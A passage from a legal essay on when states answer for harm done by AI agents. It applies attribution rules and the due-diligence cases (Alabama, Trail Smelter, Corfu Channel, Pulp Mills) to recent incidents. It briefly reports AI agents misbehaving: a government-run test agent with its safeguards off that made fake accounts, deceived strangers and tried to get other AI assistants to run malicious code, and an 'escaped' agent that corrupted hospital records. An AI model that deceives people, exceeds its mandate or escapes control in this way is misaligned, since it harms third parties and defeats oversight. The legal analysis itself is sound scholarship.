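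The older dispute over how much control is required could arise again here. A ministry might plan and supervise a contractor's campaign but let the agents choose the targets, and they could then attack hundreds of systems that no official had considered individually. The ministry could well have overall control of the campaign, but its effective control of each operation would be difficult to prove. A claimant might do better to rely on the ministry's instructions, arguing that a general order to break into a class of targets covers every target in that class. No international court has ruled on such a case.

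The UK AI Security Institute's July test is different because the institute is part of the British government. Private companies had built the models, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes, but the institute ran them, gave the agent internet access and had the safeguards turned off. Those decisions are British conduct under Article 4, and would be under Article 7 even if the staff had broken internal rules. To hold Britain responsible, a claimant must still identify an obligation that the conduct breached. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, but the British government has long doubted that this duty applies to cyber operations as a separate rule.

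The last case involves hackers tied to a government. In early December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the tool automates hacking and lets users attack many organisations in quick succession. China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposes and cracks down on hacking.

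Whether an attack by hackers "tied to" China counts as China's own act depends on what the tie is. If the hackers are officers of a Chinese ministry, Article 4 applies, even if software carried out most of the attack. If they are freelancers, the United States would have to prove that they acted on China's instructions or under its direction or control. If Chinese officials merely knew about them and did not stop them, the hacking is not China's act, though tolerating it might breach a separate duty. The Iran–United States tribunal required claimants to identify "with reasonable certainty" both the people who acted and their association with the state, and tracing an attack to a particular tool establishes neither.

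### Whether an unforeseen action is still the operator's

The British test raises a question that the 2001 rules on attribution did not have to address. Officials started the agent, but none of them told it to create fake accounts or deceive strangers. One might argue that the deception was nobody's conduct, and therefore not the state's.

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reads the Articles as resting on what human beings do or fail to do, so a state cannot be responsible for harm with no human conduct behind it. Where a soldier uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the target, the soldier's conduct is enough for attribution. An air defence system in automatic mode leaves its operator almost no time to intervene, so she looks to the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. Where a system recommends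 targets for a human to approve, but the operator cannot realistically evaluate the recommendations, the decision to adopt the system may be the better basis for attribution. Because she can find the relevant human conduct higher in the chain of command, Boutin concludes that state responsibility has no "responsibility gap".

Boutin is less comfortable with a hypothetical system so independent that its link to any human decision is too weak. One could treat such a system as an agent of the state under Article 8, and perhaps apply Article 7 when it exceeded its authority. But this would mean treating software as a subject in its own right, and she would rather preserve the human role.

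In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta objects that causation is irrelevant to attribution and that Boutin, by relying on it, absolves the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate. This is a little unfair, since she does offer, with misgivings, the route through Article 8. Gupta is right that the Commission refused to base attribution on a mere causal link, but that refusal concerns whose conduct something is. Boutin also asks what the conduct consists of, and a decision to switch on an agent must somehow be connected to the break-in that follows.

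Others have proposed changing what can count as an organ. Gupta reports that Jaemin Lee would let the words "organ" and "entity" cover an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Magdalena Pacholska concedes that this would be new law, though she and Samuli Haataja see nothing that prohibits it and think it would be useful. Gupta replies that the absence of a prohibition is not a legal basis, because the Articles use these words for human beings and groups of them. Paola Gaeta considers it enough for attribution that a state actor deployed the system, even if the system is fully autonomous.

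Gaeta's answer fits the 2026 incidents best. An agent that an official starts is a means of carrying out the official's work, much as a missile is, and a missile that veers off course is still the state's. No one needs to ask whether the agent exceeded its authority, because it never had any. The agents of 2026 ran for days without supervision, but people had given them tasks, tools and access. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that the autonomy of agents in general begins with what a human gives them.

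The missile comparison weakens when one system sets off another. The British agent tried to persuade strangers' AI assistants to run malicious code. If one had done so and then damaged a foreign network, two machines and perhaps one careless owner would have stood between the institute's decision and the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) proposes relying on objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability. Under this approach, legal causation requires a sufficiently direct and foreseeable connection. That would help a court decide how far a state's responsibility extends along such a chain, but it would not help with the Medicare case, where the chain begins with a private company.

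For fully autonomous systems, Gupta falls back on the state's duty to prevent harm from its territory, which applies even if the agent's conduct is not attributable to the state. He admits that a state could argue that it had done its best or that the system's behaviour was unforeseeable.

### Whether intent matters

Attribution does not require intent, but some breaches do. The Commission's commentary states that, unless the obligation itself contains a mental element, only the state's act matters, "independently of any intention". Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, and an agent's accident could hardly meet that requirement. Many other obligations do not specify a state of mind.

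The obligation to respect sovereignty is the one most likely to matter for an AI intrusion. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Whether this is a breach depends on whether the obligation requires intent or some other subjective element, and van Benthem looks for the answer in states' published positions on international law in cyberspace. She assumes that the obligation exists and that a state can violate it by infringing another's territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. If the obligation requires no intent, a state cannot defend itself by saying that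 it did not intend what its model did. An intent requirement would give states a reason to leave more decisions to machines.

Haataja explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* why military cyber systems are harder to keep within the law when used defensively. In a planned attack, the operators generally know the expected effects beforehand and can design the system to comply with the law. A system that counterattacks automatically has to make complex legal and factual judgments by itself, and may do damage in a country uninvolved in the original attack. Haataja would generally judge legality by the nature and extent of the effects, so good intentions would be little excuse.

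The law on honest mistakes in the use of force is unsettled. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly but genuinely believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. A state whose defensive AI misread a threat would probably argue the same, and would then have to show that it had tested the system carefully enough for the mistake to be reasonable.

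In domestic criminal law, a prosecutor has to prove the required fault against the person or company that deployed an AI agent. The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that the agent itself has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. He expects proving the deployer's fault to be very difficult. An injured state does not generally have to prove fault, but it does have to show that the conduct is attributable to another state. That is difficult in the Medicare case because the operator was not a state.

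A state that ran the agent could still plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance materially impossible. But a state cannot use this excuse if it brought about the situation or assumed the risk of it. Britain would therefore find the plea very hard to sustain, since its own institute chose the risky set-up.

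## Where the duty to prevent cross-border harm comes from

For autonomous systems, Gupta falls back on the no-harm rule. Because the rule is customary, a claimant has to show its source and scope. Lawyers usually start with three old disputes, which concerned warships that private British yards built for the American Confederacy, fumes from a Canadian smelter, and mines in Albanian waters. In each, a state had to pay for harm that its own officials had not been shown to cause. All three rulings were narrower than the rule lawyers now draw from them.

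### British-built ships in the American Civil War

The Confederacy, the breakaway southern states in the American Civil War of 1861–65, had hardly any navy and ordered ships in Britain, which had declared itself neutral. The most destructive was the *Alabama*, built at Liverpool. American diplomats warned the British government about the ship while it was being built, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship left unarmed, took on its weapons in the Azores from two supply vessels that Confederate agents had also sent from Britain, and went on to destroy about seventy American ships.

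In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the United States and Britain agreed to send the American claims to five arbitrators, one appointed by each of them and the others by Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty also set the rules the arbitrators were to apply. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from fitting out or arming a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. It had to take the same care to stop such a ship from leaving. Britain denied that these rules had been law when the *Alabama* sailed, but agreed that the arbitrators could judge its conduct by them.

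According to *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims (1872)*, the arbitrators held on 14 September 1872 that a neutral's diligence must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for the states at war. They found that Britain had fallen short because it took no effective steps in time despite the warnings, its pursuit of the escaped ship was feeble, and its colonies later let the *Alabama* into their ports instead of seizing it. Britain also argued that its own law had not given officials enough power to act. The arbitrators rejected this excuse because a state that owes due diligence cannot plead that it never gave itself the legal means to exercise it. This part of the award matters most for a technology that a country's parliament has not yet regulated.

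The arbitrators held Britain responsible for particular lapses at particular times and places, not for the whole Confederate fleet. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found that Britain had done nothing wrong up to that point. But the ship then secretly recruited men in Melbourne, in a British colony, and by three votes to two they held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after leaving that port. They found no failure by Britain over six other ships and dropped five more for lack of evidence.

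The award was a single sum of $15.5 million in gold, which Britain paid in 1873. It did not cover the profits that shipowners had hoped to earn or the American navy's costs in hunting the raiders, which a majority of three could not separate from the general cost of the war. The tribunal had also refused what the Americans called indirect claims, for losses caused by the war lasting longer. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* treats the case as one of four disputes that the two governments sent to arbitration together. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign the award, although he agreed for his own reasons that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama*.

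The Geneva award is good evidence of what due diligence requires but poor evidence of who owes it, because the rules came from a treaty and Britain had consented to them. The case concerned a neutral state's duties in wartime. Later lawyers took the idea of care in proportion to risk and applied it to dangerous activities in peacetime, which the arbitrators had not ruled on.

### The smelter at Trail

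The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada smelted lead and zinc at Trail, a town in British Columbia on the Columbia River, about seven miles from the US border. In the 1920s it built two 409-foot stacks and expanded production, and the sulphur it released rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. Much of it drifted down the valley as sulphur dioxide and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

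The dispute began privately, as the arbitrators recount in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage, and paid some farmers. Those settlements stopped after August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without the consent of most of its board. By then the two governments had taken over. They referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, a standing body for disputes along the border, which in 1931 assessed the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The commission allowed nothing for lost taxes or local businesses' lost trade, according to a United Nations summary of its report. The report did not satisfy both governments, and in 1933 the United States complained that the fumes were still doing harm.

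Under a convention of 1935, Canada agreed to "cause to be paid" the $350,000 for damage before 1932. The convention also set up a tribunal of three, with an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. The tribunal had to decide whether the smelter had done damage in Washington since the start of 1932 and what was owed for it, whether the smelter should have to refrain from damage in future, what controls it should adopt, and whether the answers about the future called for any further payment. The parties disagreed about how much damage there was. Canada had promised to comply with whatever the tribunal decided, so when the arbitrators wrote in 1938 that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, they were describing a treaty promise.

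The United States asked for just over $2.1 million, including interest. Its experts blamed the fumes for the state of the forests, while Canada's blamed insects, drought, fire and bad logging. The tribunal thought the witnesses were honest but suspected that each side had given too much weight to its own explanation. It also rejected both sides' theory that winds near the ground carried the gas. Recorders many miles apart had picked up fumes at almost the same moment, which suggested that the gas travelled down the valley high up and sank when the morning sun warmed the ground.

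In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, with $16,000 for timber and the rest for farmland and other land. When a loss could not be calculated exactly, the arbitrators followed the US Supreme Court and accepted a "just and reasonable inference" from the evidence, so that a wrongdoer would not escape liability because the harm was hard to measure. They were much stricter about the kind of loss, and awarded nothing to shopkeepers whose customers had become poorer because that damage was too indirect. The United States also failed to prove harm to livestock or to property in the nearest town.

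The United States had also claimed damages for a violation of its sovereignty, but the only item it listed for this claim was the cost of its own investigations. The tribunal held that the convention did not cover such costs, so it never decided whether fumes crossing the border violated American sovereignty. In 1941 the tribunal refused those costs again, along with a new claim for $34,807, because the United States had not proved any injury since October 1937. The two payments totaled $428,000, and both were based on the convention.

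### The 1941 principle and the emission limits

In its second award, in March 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal considered the smelter's future operation and stated the rule that made the case famous. It held that a state has no right to use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

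The Trail Smelter tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, and no one had shown it one. The convention required it to apply American as well as international law, so it looked at US Supreme Court rulings in suits between American states. The Court had refused Missouri's request to stop sewage from Illinois, partly because Missouri's own towns polluted the river in the same way. It had also refused to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme that New York opposed, because equally reliable experts disagreed about its effects. But it had ruled for Georgia against copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing Georgia's forests. The tribunal reasoned that the Court's approach to disputes between half-sovereign states was a fair guide for fully sovereign ones, at least where international law had no contrary rule. It also cited a Swiss court's view that one canton asked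 too much in wanting a neighbour's shooting range made completely safe.

In the American cases, the Supreme Court required "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" before it would control another state's future conduct, which it regarded as an extraordinary power. The Trail tribunal used the two conditions for the same purpose. It had awarded the $78,000 three years earlier on the looser test of reasonable inference, so a state that wants only compensation can argue that "clear and convincing evidence" is too high a standard. Even the tribunal's order for the future required the smelter to avoid any damage for which private individuals could recover in American courts, and such damage need not be very serious. Later statements of the no-harm rule nonetheless turned "serious consequence" into a threshold for the whole duty, though they lowered it to significant harm.

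The emission limits were based on an experiment that ran from 1938 to 1940. Two scientists whom the governments had originally nominated directed the smelter's operations while their staff studied the valley's air with balloons, aeroplane flights and automatic recorders. Canada paid for the work. The permanent rules then capped the sulphur at between zero and 11 tons an hour, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and air turbulence. If the recorder at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border, showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind direction was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them entirely if the air was still. The restriction lasted until the reading had stayed at 0.2 parts per million or below for an hour. Rain or snow required a further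 cut.

The company had to send monthly figures to both governments. After 1942, either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a small commission of scientists would decide. Within weeks of the award, the two scientists noticed that reading the limits literally would often shut down the whole plant. The tribunal had never wanted to close the smelter, and it confirmed that the limits applied only to the roasting of ore. It also refused an American proposal to make the smelter pay a fixed sum whenever the fumes passed a certain concentration, because this would have hampered production unnecessarily.

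The tribunal added that compensation would be due for future damage even if the smelter obeyed every rule, once the two governments had agreed how to handle such claims. That is closer to liability without a breach than to due diligence. The arbitrators did not ask in either award whether Canadian officials had been careless. They held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which would now sound like attributing the company's conduct to the state, but they then described Canada's duty as making sure that the company behaved properly.

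This mixture has allowed lawyers to cite the case for quite different propositions. The encyclopedia entry *Trail Smelter Arbitration* calls it the first decision to recognise international liability for damage to another country even where no existing treaty had created a duty to prevent it. This is half right. The duty that the tribunal described for the future did not depend on a treaty, because the arbitrators said that it existed "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". But Canada paid because it had agreed to pay. (The slag that the smelter dumped in the river was another matter: the United States produced no evidence on it in the 1930s, and it reached an American court only much later, in a suit against the company.)

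### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The Corfu Channel runs between the Greek island of Corfu and the mainland, partly through Albanian waters. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines there, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy returned without Albania's consent, swept the channel and found more mines. Britain took the matter to the UN Security Council, which recommended in April 1947 that the two governments take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The dispute became the Court's first contentious case.

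Nobody has ever established who laid the mines. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia, then Albania's ally, had laid them with Albania's agreement, and it produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The Court found this evidence insufficient, so the case against Albania depended on what its government had known about the mines.

In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of every unlawful act committed there, and does not shift the burden of proof onto it. But because such control also means that a foreign victim can seldom obtain direct proof, the Court allowed the victim, in this case Britain, "a more liberal recourse" to inferences and circumstantial evidence. The official headnote uses the term "concordant inferences", meaning inferences from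 separate facts that all point to the same conclusion. These had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, so the rule widened the kinds of evidence Britain could use without lowering the degree of certainty it had to reach.

The Court inferred from two groups of facts that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. First, Albania had watched the channel closely. It had fired on British warships there in May 1946 and insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, yet after the explosions it showed no interest in finding out who had mined its waters. Second, naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast reported that lookouts at the normal posts must have noticed anyone laying mines so close to the shore.

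Because Albania knew about the minefield, it had a duty to announce it to shipping in general and to warn the approaching British ships, but it did neither. In the passage reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the Court based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of navigation, and every state's duty not to knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. It did not rely on the Hague Convention on mines, which applied only in wartime. Because none of the Court's grounds depended on a treaty, the case became much more useful to later claimants than an ordinary dispute about mines would have been.

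The International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), records a vote of 11 to 5 against Albania. The journal comment *Corfu Channel Case* notes that the Soviet judge, Sergei Krylov, dissented. He objected to condemning a state on probabilities. His objection has some force, because a government that really had missed the minelaying would have struggled to prove that it didn't know. The majority responded by requiring that no reasonable doubt remain, and the experts' visit gave it stronger evidence than suspicion.

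The Court held by 14 votes to 2 that British ships had been entitled to pass through the strait in October, but it found unanimously that Britain's minesweeping in November had violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain had argued that it needed to secure the mines as evidence before someone removed them. The Court rejected any right to enter another state's waters for that purpose, even when that state had failed in its own duties. Under the judgment, an injured state may not seize the evidence itself, but a court will draw conclusions from what the other state must have seen. A state whose proof is in a foreign company's computer logs would probably have to rely on the same kind of inference.

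### The unpaid judgment

In December 1949 the Court set the compensation Albania owed Britain at £843,947, for the loss of one destroyer, damage to another, and the deaths and injuries of sailors. Albania said that the Court had no power to set the amount, took no part in that stage of the case, and did not pay. The Court could do no more for Britain, which had no means of collecting the debt.

Britain then tried to collect from Albanian gold that German troops had taken from Rome during the war. Britain, France and the United States were holding the gold for return to its owners, and Italy also claimed it. In 1954 the International Court of Justice refused to rule on the competing claims because it would have had to decide whether Albania, which was not before the Court, had wronged Italy. The gold stayed in London for four more decades.

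Albania and Britain settled only after Albania's communist government had fallen and the two countries had restored diplomatic relations. In 1992 Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to release about 1,570 kilograms of the gold. They made the exchange in 1996, nearly fifty years after the explosions. The judgment had been worth about $2.4 million at the exchange rate of late 1949, so Britain received less than the original amount, with no interest. Albania got back gold worth several times what it paid. Withholding the gold probably did more than the judgment to secure payment, although Britain would have had little justification for withholding it without the judgment.

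### Whether these cases add up to a general rule

Trail Smelter is the case that environmental lawyers cite most, but it is also the easiest of the three to attack. Canada had agreed to pay for proven damage before the tribunal met, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada would otherwise have owed anything. The convention required the arbitrators to apply American law and to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned". They had no international pollution case to follow, and their order applied only while "the present conditions in the Columbia River Valley" lasted. A sceptic can fairly call the award a settlement tailored to two friendly neighbours.

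The Trail Smelter tribunal wrote that American law conformed to international law, and cited earlier decisions "from the Alabama case onward" for a state's duty to protect other states from harmful acts by people within its jurisdiction. Canada had not disputed that principle. Both governments also had reason to want a rule they could accept whether they were the injured state or the source of the harm, because, as the arbitrators observed, an American company might one day injure Canadian interests. But Canada's failure to object is far from enough to establish a rule of customary international law.

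In 1972, states meeting at Stockholm declared that each state must ensure that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The International Court of Justice treated this duty as part of international law in 1996 and applied a due diligence version of it in 2010. A claimant today can rely on those rulings without showing that the arbitrators in the 1941 Trail Smelter case had enough legal authority for stating the same duty.

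The sentence from *Corfu Channel* that the Court quoted in 2010 refers to knowingly allowing the use of territory, but the older cases do not agree on how much a government must know. Albania was responsible because it knew about the mines, and the Court did not decide whether careless ignorance would have been enough. Under the rules in the *Alabama* case, it was enough that Britain had "reasonable ground to believe" that a ship was meant for war, and American diplomats had provided ample evidence. At Trail the question did not arise because the smelter's stacks were visible to everyone. The question could decide a claim over an AI agent that a company tests in private. If only actual knowledge counts, a government that never asks what its laboratories are doing will seldom be in breach.

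## What due diligence requires of a state today

Under the standard that courts now apply to environmental harm, a state can breach its duty of due diligence through careless ignorance. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) assess a risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government gains nothing by failing to investigate. The International Court of Justice went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding that due diligence requires states to seek out the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is.

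That opinion is the latest of five rulings since 2010 that give the standard most of its present content. All five concern the environment. Two are judgments, which bind only the states in the case, and three are advisory opinions.

### A duty of conduct

Lawyers call the duty to prevent cross-border harm an obligation of conduct because it requires effort rather than a particular result. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide but cannot be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances. In 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to environmental harm, saying that a state is responsible if it failed to take all the preventive measures within its power.

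The reason for this compromise is clearest in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). A company can mine "the Area", the seabed beyond national limits, only if a state sponsors it, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The tribunal's seabed chamber held that this requires the sponsor to make the best possible efforts, not to guarantee compliance, and that the sponsor is liable only for its own failure to make those efforts. The judges thought it would be unreasonable to make a state answer for every violation by a company, but equally unsatisfactory to say only that private conduct is not the state's. They also pointed to the French text of the convention, which uses *veiller à*, "to watch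 over".

Under the convention, a sponsoring state also has a defence against liability for damage caused by its contractor if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate for making the contractor comply. Customary law has no written defence of this kind, but a state accused of breaching the no-harm rule would make much the same argument.

### Rules that someone enforces

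The case of the pulp mills on the River Uruguay shows what a court expects of a government that hosts a private plant. Uruguay authorised two large mills on its bank of the river, which forms part of its border with Argentina. A Spanish company planned one mill and a Finnish company planned the other, which began operating in 2007. Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the river.

In its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance", and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. Argentina lost on this point because it did not prove that Uruguay had failed to supervise the mill or that the mill's discharges had breached the treaty. But the Court found that Uruguay had breached the treaty by authorising the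 works before it had informed the joint river commission and completed the required notification and negotiation. It treated this finding as sufficient redress, and the mill stayed open.

The 2025 opinion deals more directly with private companies. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions because the companies' conduct is not attributable to them. The Court replied that the question of attribution does not arise when the complaint is that the state failed to regulate. Passing no law, or a plainly inadequate one, is the state's own omission. This reasoning fits the *Alabama* award, in which the arbitrators refused to let Britain rely on gaps in its own legislation.

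### What moves the standard up or down

The seabed chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Later rulings identify the factors it varies with, the most important of which is risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Prevention Articles expressly cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so the rule can apply to a chemical plant that leaks a little every year and to a dam that will almost certainly never burst. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care the state must take. In seabed mining, the chamber expected exploration to require more care than prospecting, and exploitation to require more than either.

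Judges call the most demanding standard of due diligence "stringent". In May 2024 ITLOS issued an advisory opinion on greenhouse gases and the oceans, requested by a group of small island states. According to IISD's *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change*, the tribunal considered the standard stringent because the harm to the marine environment could be serious and irreversible. The International Court of Justice adopted the word in 2025 for harm to the climate system and referred to a heightened degree of vigilance. It relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and regarded the risk as "indisputably established". A claimant would have more trouble applying that standard to a field where experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

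Scientific doubt does not excuse a government from acting. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a state must take precautions where the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and the International Court of Justice agreed in 2025. Neither court said how plausible the indications must be. A near miss at a similar plant would presumably be enough, but a purely theoretical worry might not be.

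How much a government must know is less clear, because the *Corfu Channel* judgment refers to a state "knowingly" allowing the use of its territory. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from that case. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action by the state could prevent or reduce it. The paper then describes the modern position a little more loosely, saying that the state should be aware of the risk or anticipate it. That is closer to the environmental rulings, which require a state to investigate. Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) argues that the duty has long covered what a vigilant government ought to have known, and that better technology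 raises how much others can expect a state to know. Oyarzábal is a member of the International Law Commission and was urging it to examine the point more thoroughly, so his argument is not yet the Commission's position.

Control matters because a government cannot prevent what it has no power over. In the Srebrenica case, the Court asked how effectively Serbia could influence the people likely to commit genocide, considering factors such as its distance from the events and its political ties to those people. Control is usually easier to establish over a company at home, because the government can inspect its premises, withhold a permit and take it to court. Control is less certain if the company is incorporated in one country and runs its machines in another, since each government then has power over only part of the activity.

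Finally, the courts consider the state's means. The commentary to the Prevention Articles sets a higher standard for a state with a developed economy and a well-organised government than for one without them, and the United Nations text of the 2025 opinion quotes this passage with approval. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or use the relevant science may not be in breach when it fails to act on it. But the Court refused to divide the world simply into developed and developing countries, and it said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. States are expected to use readily available technology that would reduce the risk, though its cost matters.

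A capacity-based standard gives companies a reason to move to countries with less capacity. The seabed chamber held that a sponsor's general duties are the same for rich and poor states, because otherwise mining companies might look for sponsors "of convenience" with lighter regulation. It allowed differences mainly in how states apply precaution. The 2025 opinion gives capacity a larger role. This is easier to justify for greenhouse gases, which every country emits, than for a dangerous industry that a government has chosen to attract.

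International standards can make it easier to assess whether a state has exercised due diligence, and even non-binding technical norms may count. For climate change, the Court considered that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith probably does most of what customary law requires. A state outside those treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies meet the customary standard. Where no treaty exists, neither side has that benchmark, and the tribunal has to use general principles and industry practice to determine what a careful government would have done.

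### When a state must assess the risk first

In 2015, the International Court of Justice ruled on two related disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border. Costa Rica had built a road beside the river, much of it very close to the bank, without first assessing its environmental impact. Each country accused the other of starting work without studying the harm it might do across the border.

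The Court described the duty in steps. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the other state and consult it in good faith where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

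The Court found that Nicaragua did not have to carry out an environmental impact assessment, because the evidence did not show that its planned dredging carried a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica breached its duty to assess its road project, which required an assessment because of the road's length, its closeness to the river and the danger of sediment washing into a protected wetland area. Costa Rica argued that it had acted in an emergency, but the Court found that it had not shown one that would justify skipping the assessment. The studies it carried out after work had begun did not meet the duty, because a state must examine the risk beforehand.

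Yet Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused significant harm, and the Court declared the breach but awarded no compensation. The case is the clearest example of a state breaching its duty of prevention when nobody has shown significant harm. It also shows that such a ruling has limited value to a government seeking compensation.

In its 2025 opinion, the Court treated impact assessments as one application of a wider rule that states must assess environmental risks. Customary international law does not prescribe what an assessment must contain, so each state must diligently decide this in its own law or when it authorises the project. For risks that build up from many sources, general procedures covering a whole class of activities may be reasonable, but the Court still called for individual assessments of particularly significant projects.

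### The Prevention Articles, from permit to alarm

The Prevention Articles of 2001 arrange these duties in the order a government would meet them. The Articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant cross-border harm through their physical consequences. "Significant" means more than detectable but need not mean "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. A faint trace of a chemical in a river would not qualify, but a level that forces farmers to stop irrigating probably would.

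The Articles cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. Under the commentary, this requires a physical link between the activity and its effects across the border, such as drifting smoke or rising water. Harm from economic policy is therefore excluded. If a central bank raises interest rates and ruins borrowers abroad, the Articles do not apply, however large and foreseeable the losses. It is disputed whether corrupted data can supply the physical link.

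An activity within this scope, or a major change to one, needs the origin state's prior authorisation. A state that introduces such a permit system must also apply it to activities already under way. If the operator does not meet the permit's conditions, the state must take appropriate action, which may include withdrawing the permit. The state must base its decision to authorise on an assessment of the possible cross-border harm. It may leave the assessment to the operator, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the assessment is done and for evaluating the result.

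If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the origin state must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It should then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Any of the states concerned can request consultations to seek a solution that balances their interests equitably. The factors they weigh include the degree of risk, the means of reducing it, the value of the activity, the cost of prevention and the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home. If the talks fail, the origin state may still authorise the activity, but it must take the affected state's interests into account.

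A government that suspects a dangerous activity in a neighbouring state can also start the process itself by sending a documented explanation of its concern and asking for notification. If the origin state disagrees, it must explain why, and the other state can insist on consultations. During consultations the origin state must, if asked, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. The origin state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that protects industrial secrets, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. For advanced technology, this exception could remove much of the duty to inform.

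The Articles also require states to prepare contingency plans and, once an emergency occurs, to give warning "without delay" by the fastest means available. OpenAI's belated email to Australia would have fallen far short of this duty if a government had sent it. But the US government could not have passed on a warning that OpenAI had not given it, so the legal question would be whether a diligent government would have required the company to report.

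These provisions do not all have the same authority. The courts have endorsed the duties to assess, notify and consult as part of customary environmental law, and ITLOS and the International Court of Justice have cited the Commission's commentary on due diligence. The judges did not treat the general six-month wait as custom in any of the five rulings. The 2025 opinion also states the duty to notify less strictly than the Articles do, saying that due diligence "sometimes" requires notification.

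### The questions a tribunal would ask

A tribunal hearing a claim over a private company's accident would probably ask questions like those below. The last column applies them to the hospital whose records an escaped AI agent corrupted, assuming the no-harm rule covers such damage.

| Question | What the tribunal would examine | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state have power over the activity? | Territory, jurisdiction and practical means of stopping it | Yes, if the company ran the test at home; less clear if it used computers abroad |
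| Was there a risk of significant cross-border harm? | Probability and severity together, as they stood before the accident | Probably, if the agent could break into networks and had some route to the internet |
| Did the government know, or should it have known? | Warnings, earlier accidents, published research and its own efforts to find out | No official knew of the test, but similar escapes elsewhere would count as warnings |
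| Did its rules fit the risk? | Laws, permits and international standards | The claim would be strong if no rule covered tests inside companies |
| Did it enforce them? | Inspection, monitoring and penalties | A safety rule that nobody checked would be a poor defence |
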